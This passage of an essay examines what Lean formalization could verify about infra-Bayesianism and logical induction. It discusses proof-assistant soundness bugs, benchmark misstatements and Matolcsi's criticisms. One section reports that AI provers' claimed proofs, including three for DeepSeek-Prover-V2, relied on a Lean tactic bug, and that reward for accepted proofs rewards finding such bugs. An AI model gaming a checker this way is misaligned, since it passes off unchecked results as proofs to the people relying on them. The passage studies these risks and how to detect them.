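Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it. Unlike the Collatz bug, it did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be dishonest. Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, among many others.

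The fault that Trail of Bits described in September was outside the kernel. Lean can compile a function into fast machine code, and one tactic lets a proof rely on the result of running that code. For one extreme input, the compiled version of a basic text-handling function gave a different answer from the function's definition, and combining the two answers produced a contradiction. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

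A second kernel could not have caught the error in the compiled code, because kernels don't run that code. But Lean adds an extra axiom when a proof relies on compiled code, so anyone who listed the axioms behind the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem would have seen that it depended on more than the standard ones. Comparator rejects such proofs automatically.

These faults matter more when AI systems write the proofs, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards finding bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0: a search tactic could appear to succeed without producing a properly checked theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

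For a formalization of LF-duality, the remaining risk at this level seems small. The formalizer could run current versions of two independent kernels and list the axioms, which takes computer time but hardly any expert time. If someone later found another kernel bug, anyone could recheck the same files without understanding infra-Bayesianism.

### Errors in the formal statement

Benchmarks for AI provers are a good place to look for misstatements, because they contain thousands of formal statements paired with informal ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks in thirteen versions, with 10,318 problems altogether. They obtained 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, for example that a statement divides by something that might be zero. In 398 cases the program could prove that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that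 nothing could satisfy the hypotheses. (One sentence in the paper gives 399.)

Neither total is a count of misstatements. The thirteen versions include several copies of the same problems, and 199 of the 398 proven faults are axioms in ProverBench. Such an axiom lets a prover assume something it should have to prove, but the problem's statement may still be correct. Leaving out those axioms and taking one version of each benchmark gives smaller numbers:

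| Benchmark | Problems | Proven faults other than axioms |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 9 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 5 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 version | 488 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 |

That is 162 faults in 6,844 problems, or about 2.4 per hundred. The true rate of misstatement is probably higher, because the program can't check whether a consistent, true statement means the same as the original problem. Careful correction by hand helped with ProofNet, where the number of proven faults fell from five to one.

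AI models can look for differences in meaning, but they raise many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Newer models may do better.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to judge a formal statement. In a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space, the reader has to find a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T, and on which T still takes all its values. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem doesn't need this condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does. The axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, implies that the null space has a complement in any vector space, and this complement is the required subspace. The Lean statement is therefore true, and stronger than the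 textbook's.

This is undergraduate linear algebra, where any reader can look up the definitions. A formalization also imports them from Mathlib, where hundreds of other proofs depend on them and would probably have failed if they were wrong. The definition of an inframeasure, however, would be new, and perhaps only a few theorems would use it. Very few people could tell whether it was right. In 2023 David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory under Kosoy, reported Kosoy's estimate that three people in the world fully understood the original sequence.

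It isn't always clear which definition to formalize. Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their original sequence as an introduction, partly because its notation is obsolete. The forum comment *Kosoy's infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)* mentions several varieties of infra-Bayesian belief and favours sets of measures, each with total mass at most 1. A formalizer therefore has to say which version a Lean theorem covers, and a later post might use a different one.

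Some misstatements are noticed because nobody can prove them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the statements were corrected by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But a statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended theorem. The automated prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and the weakness was noticed only when Aristotle found a trivial proof. A formalizer who struggles with a theorem for weeks and succeeds only after adjusting a definition should therefore check whether the adjustment made the theorem too easy.

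The easiest way to catch a mistake in a formal definition or theorem statement is to test it on small examples. For example, a formal definition should give the right worst-case values for bets on the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The expectation under a unit mass at a single point should satisfy the definition of an inframeasure, and lim inf should not. Testing the repaired LF-duality theorem on the unit mass would also reveal the wrong reading of its infima.

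General lemmas can check more cases. For example, the worst-case expectation over a set containing only one probability distribution should equal the ordinary expectation. For any list of conditions, the formalizer should also prove that at least one object meets them all. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem would have failed this test, because its condition that a sequence have no shorter period was written so that no sequence could satisfy it. Kosoy's original infra-Bayesian logic would have failed it too.

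A more laborious option is to have two people write the definitions separately and then prove in Lean that they are equivalent. For example, ProofNet's first version defined a perfect set as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, and a later version used Mathlib's definition. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but Lean users need a proof before they can swap them. If two versions of "inframeasure" were not equivalent, the failed proof would show where the readings differed. Both formalizers could still make the same mistake, particularly if they used the same general-purpose library definition, so Diffractor or Kosoy should also read the final statements.

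### Matolcsi's criticism of infra-Bayesianism

Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics, spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism and posted a mostly critical review in February 2023. His main objections have little to do with whether the proofs are correct.

Matolcsi had expected the long mathematical posts to solve a large part of the problems they started from. He found mostly definitions, theory-building and conjectures, with very few results showing that infra-Bayesian agents have a good property that AIXI lacks. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Matolcsi thought the output was impressive for a theory that basically two people had developed in a few years. But he saw no strong evidence that the approach was especially promising, and he advised newcomers to try building their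 own framework first.

A formalization can't answer this objection, because it would contain the same theorems. But it would make the objection easier to assess, since a reader could count how many of the exactly stated theorems describe how well an agent performs.

In the comments, Kosoy gave an example of the kind of property Matolcsi was looking for. A standard reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best possible reward in repeated games that resemble Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game satisfies a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, pseudocausality excludes games in which the reward depends on what the agent would do after an observation that can never occur.

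A formal proof could directly address that claim, and whoever wrote it would have to state the condition exactly, but it could not settle whether the condition is reasonable. Kosoy leans towards thinking that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in the excluded games, because an agent that observes something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis to learn. A reader replied that a good learner should be able to solve those problems too.

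The same reader objected to how the original theory handles Newcomb's problem. It gives an agent infinite reward if its action contradicts the prediction, so Murphy never chooses a wrong prediction. The reader thought this merely put the desired answer in by hand. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory exclude the contradictory cases without an infinite reward, and that the important point was what agents can learn. Lean could confirm that the agent makes the desired choice in either version, but that would not answer the reader's objection.

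Matolcsi also doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will resemble any idealized agent closely enough for theorems about it to help. He asks whether British generals would have predicted Napoleon's movements better if they had understood the mathematical difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making. No proof about ideal agents can show that real systems resemble them closely enough. A theorem about agents that only approximate the ideal might help, but someone would still have to show that a real system was a good enough approximation.

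### The monotonicity principle

His most serious objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, where an agent's values depend on which computations the universe runs. Under the monotonicity principle, such an agent can't assign a negative value to any computation. If a simulation contains a person being tortured, the agent can at worst be indifferent to whether it runs.

In April 2023 Matolcsi argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same result if the badness of n copies of the same suffering grows more slowly than n, an assumption about values that he finds natural. He imagines offering the agent a deal in which it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream.

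Suppose the badness of n copies of the suffering is √n, one of the possibilities he suggests. The agent knows nothing about some parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, so in the worst case Murphy has already filled them with N copies of this exact suffering. Accepting the deal then increases the total badness from √N to √(N + 1), a difference of about 1/(2√N). If N is a trillion, the difference is 0.0000005. Murphy has not added any copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would make the outcome better. So the agent accepts if the ice cream is worth even a millionth of the badness of the first copy. If badness were proportional to n, the deal would add a full unit of badness and the agent would refuse.

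Kosoy replied that the argument needs the further assumption that, as far as the agent knows, anything might be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesianism in general doesn't assume this, but physicalism does, because the assumption gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its picture of the world. Kosoy conjectured that these properties matter for learning but did not know whether they were necessary.

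Kosoy had also suggested that the principle might do little harm in a finite universe, where creating suffering would use up room for happiness. Matolcsi thought that an agent following the principle might still put the Earth's population in labour camps if this let it reach a slightly larger part of the universe. Kosoy answered that nobody was proposing to build a powerful AI on the first set of philosophical assumptions that came to mind, and that the work only indicated directions for research.

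Another reader thought the problem was the idea of Murphy. On a test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20% on average. Scrambling the answers of someone who would have scored 90% will almost certainly lower the score, as a pessimist would predict, but scrambling the answers of someone who deliberately chose only wrong ones can't lower it and will probably raise it. The reader proposed a Murphy who pushes outcomes towards what random change would produce instead of towards the worst case, but didn't know how this would affect the existing proofs. With a formal library, someone could change the definition and see which proofs Lean no longer accepted. They would still need to investigate each failure, since a theorem can remain true after its proof stops working.

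Lean could also settle part of the dispute between Matolcsi and Kosoy. A formalizer could state Matolcsi's argument as a theorem, with a limit on the number of hidden copies as an explicit hypothesis, and work out when the agent accepts the deal. No proof assistant can decide whether an agent that accepts it is tolerable, because that is an ethical question.

If adding a computation can never lower a physicalist agent's value, then two such agents can't have opposite goals unless both are indifferent to everything. The proof is short. Any computation that raised one agent's value would lower the other's, so adding a computation can't change either value. A debate protocol relies on opposed debaters, so its guarantees wouldn't apply to physicalist agents even if the protocol's proof were flawless.

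LessWrong's index lists an April 2025 post by Marcus Ogren, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, with no comments. If a version without the monotonicity principle replaces the original, a formalization of the original will correctly record a theory its users have abandoned.

### Which criterion should a logical inductor satisfy?

A logical inductor's prices converge to $1 for every sentence the theory proves and to $0 for every sentence it refutes. Diffractor showed that a market using these limiting prices from the first day fails the logical induction criterion, though we might expect it to be better than the inductor. One participant in a forum discussion called this result "pretty troubling".

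The digits of π show how this can happen. Suppose that each day a trader considers one sentence of the form "this digit of π is a 7". On day n it picks a digit so far out that the list of proved sentences won't show whether the sentence is true before day 2n. It buys one share if the price is zero, none if the price is $1, and part of a share at prices in between, which keeps its behaviour continuous. The limiting prices are already correct, so the trader buys only false sentences and pays nothing for them.

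By day 1,000, the list has not settled about the last 500 of these sentences. If 90% of them are false, the trader holds about 450 shares in them. All 450 sentences are true in some world that is still plausible, so the trader's net worth there is at least $450. This figure grows without limit over time, although the trader never risks any money. By definition, the trader exploits the market, even though every share it owns will turn out to be worthless. Against an actual logical inductor, it would have to pay about 10 cents a share.

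Another participant found Diffractor's result puzzling but far from damaging, and described two ways to change the criterion. A weaker version would allow constant prices. A "universal" version would require a method of setting prices to succeed with every possible list of proved sentences. The participant thought the 2016 paper should have used the universal version. With a single list, someone could satisfy the weaker criterion by building the answers into the market, which would be foreknowledge rather than reasoning.

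According to this participant, who credited the proof mostly to Sam Eisenstat, the weaker criterion and the original become equivalent once both are made universal. If so, the choice between them matters much less. The existing construction would also remain valid, because it already works for any list.

A formal proof could address this criticism more directly than the others. The participant recalled the equivalence from memory, warned that it might require extra technical assumptions, and later confirmed that it was still not written up. A machine-checked proof would establish whether the equivalence is true and which assumptions it needs. People could still disagree about whether freedom from exploitation is the right standard for reasoning about mathematics, but they would know which versions of the standard differ.

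### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

Neither the original criterion nor its universal version constrains the prices on any particular day. Suppose a logical inductor's prices were changed so that every sentence cost 50 cents for the first million days. A given trader could gain or lose only a finite amount during that time, and the prices afterwards would match the original inductor's, so the altered market would still satisfy the criterion. A complete Lean proof of every theorem about logical inductors would therefore not show whether the price of a sentence on day 1,000,000 was sensible.

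Lean can check a theorem about day 1,000,000, but someone has to find one first. The explicit limits on each trader's profits could be a starting point, although for most traders they are too large to be useful.

Infra-Bayesian learning theory has a similar problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) concludes that the general guarantees anyone can currently prove about infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", though Matolcsi thinks the theory may be getting closer to the problem. The guarantees also barely address traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. An agent may have no safe way to learn that an action is fatal, and Matolcsi notes that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to deal with this. A formal statement would at least have to include any assumption that excludes traps, so a reader could see when the guarantee doesn't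 apply.

Kosoy has pointed out that it is easy to design an algorithm that eventually does well if we don't care how long it takes. The algorithm can treat each complete policy as a separate option and learn by trial and error which one earns the most reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions after each of 20 possible observations. It then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies, so trying each of them once takes more than a million rounds. A learner that exploited regularities in the environment might need far fewer. Lean would accept a correct convergence theorem for either algorithm. To distinguish them, we need a bound on how much reward each loses while it is still learning. Bounds of this kind are the goal of the newer papers on infra-Bayesian bandits and decision-estimation theory.
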